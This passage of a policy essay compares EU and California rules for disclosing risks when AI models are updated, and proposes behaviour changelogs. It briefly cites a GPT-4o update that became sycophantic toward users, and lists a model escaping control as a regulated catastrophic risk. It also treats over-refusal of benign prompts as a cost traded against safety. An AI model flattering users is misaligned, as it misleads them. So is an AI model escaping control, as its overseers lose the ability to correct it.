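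The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have judged its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it. In both cases, the developer must know the model well enough to make the comparison and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

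A second model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if three conditions hold. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of its general abilities and those relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

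A model with this status still needs a risk report before release, but the developer may skip several other duties:

- It need not bring in independent evaluators before release, or give them free access to the model afterward.
- It need not update its report every six months, if the status covers every systemic risk it has identified.
- It need not publish a summary of the report.

If the reference model later loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete what it skipped.

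This mostly tests capability, while the comparisons in system cards mostly test behavior. A new flagship model will usually fail it by being more capable, even if it refuses dangerous requests more reliably than the old one. The status is more useful for a smaller, cheaper model that follows a flagship. A model that had become worse at refusing could easily meet the second condition, since the required tests measure only what it can do. The third condition should catch the decline in refusals, but only if the developer knows about it, and a developer who hasn't tested refusals may not.

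The European Commission text partly addresses this objection. Developers must allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" and must justify the status to the AI Office. This puts more of the burden of proof on the developer than OpenAI's definition of "comparable" does, though the text doesn't specify the size of the margin. The rule about reference models also seems to prevent small losses from accumulating across releases, because on a natural reading, a model that was only partly assessed can't serve as the reference for the next one.

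For ordinary updates, the more important rule is that the developer must redo the full assessment and update its report before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training that alters the model's tendencies can be such a change. The report must describe the different versions of the model, compare their scores and include the specification and system prompt. Each update needs a changelog with a version number and a date. All of this goes to the AI Office, with at most a summary made public.

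METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write these rules into its own policy, though METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doesn't present the draft as its recommendation. The draft copies the exemptions but adds light, possibly automated tests after every phase of post-training, so even an update that changed only a model's behavior would get some testing.

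#### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), which established the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model of this kind or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. A card published 24 days after an update, as OpenAI's was in October 2025, would be too late if the update counted as substantial.

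The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, plus the developer's website and contact information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to compare the model with the previous version, so they could comply fully without saying whether the new one is more dangerous, though a careful reader could compare the two reports.

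The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, which lets a company choose a definition that few updates meet. But the company must follow the definition it publishes, so outsiders can at least see it and complain if the company ignores it. Smaller developers must also report substantial modifications but don't have to publish a framework. The computing threshold leaves another gap, because a developer that trains an equally capable model more efficiently may fall below it.

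#### Whether either reaches everyday harms

California's SB 53 does not cover a chatbot's answers about self-harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. If an update led a chatbot to give worse answers to thousands of suicidal people, any resulting deaths would be separate incidents, and none would fall into these categories.

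The EU's code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the European Commission lists "public mental health" among the examples to consider. A developer could decide that emotional reliance on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is a systemic risk. It could also exclude such reliance, because systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models have given bad advice about self-harm for years.

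The code addresses such harms more directly after they happen. If a model's involvement leads to a death, the developer must report it to the AI Office within 10 days of learning of the involvement. For serious harm to physical or mental health, the deadline is 15 days. The AI Office could therefore learn of individual suicides but never learn that the model's self-harm score had fallen before release. GPT-5.6 Sol's regression on self-harm conversations became public because OpenAI chose to publish it, which neither text clearly required.

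### Behavior changelogs

Where the law requires nothing, users depend on what developers tell them about an update. Programmers have long kept changelogs, dated lists of what changed in each version. Many also use semantic versioning, which numbers versions so that an update from 1.1 to 1.2 should break nothing but one from 1.2 to 2.0 might. Chishti and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to extend semantic versioning to language models with "behavioral fingerprints", compact records of how each version responds to a set of tasks. They think it works best for people who control the model themselves, and that customers can't learn from a single fingerprint whether their own applications will break. Abbas and colleagues propose instead that every report on a deployed system include a section on updates, showing how results on the regression set changed and which earlier abilities the system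 lost.

For the 1,000-prompt example used earlier, a short entry could read: "Safe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts fell from 96% to 95% (95% interval for the change, −2.4 to +0.4 points). Thirty answers became unsafe and twenty became safe. Refusals of 1,000 benign prompts fell from 10% to 6%. We tested both versions this week under the same policy, without a system prompt." A reader could then see the trade between safe answers and fewer refusals, and judge how certain it is. With a list of the prompts whose results changed, a customer could also check whether the newly unsafe answers concerned its own subject.

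Current release notes rarely go that far. Chishti and colleagues complain that providers describe general improvements and seldom disclose regressions. This criticism is fair to most shorter announcements but too harsh on the best recent system cards. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". It has been clearer about when than about what, because it gives a shutdown date and a recommended replacement for each retiring API model but doesn't compare how the two behave. It recommends GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving models as different as GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5.1, but its August card compares Sol mainly with GPT-5.5 Instant. A company moving from GPT-4 has to make the comparison itself before OpenAI shuts GPT-4 down. OpenAI could include the comparison in the retirement notice, while both models are still running and customers have months to act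 on the result.

One objection to disclosure is that a list of weaknesses helps attackers. It would be bad to publish a detailed note that a model has become easier to trick into helping with biological weapons, and developers could give such findings to regulators and vetted testers instead. The risk is much smaller for changes involving gore, self-harm or flattery, because anyone can discover them by talking to the model for an afternoon. Parents and customers also gain more from a warning about these changes than attackers do.

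Developers don't always know what they have changed. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle, so even an honest changelog written on launch day would have left out the sycophancy. Developers should therefore report measured changes as well as intended ones, and correct the changelog when users find others.

A changelog has to cover the whole product, because users can't tell a new model from a new router. According to Wu, OpenAI first mentioned on September 2, 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, and Turley explained the switching on X on September 27. Someone who had paid to keep GPT-4o could easily have missed both. Users would have been more likely to see a dated note beside the model selection menu.
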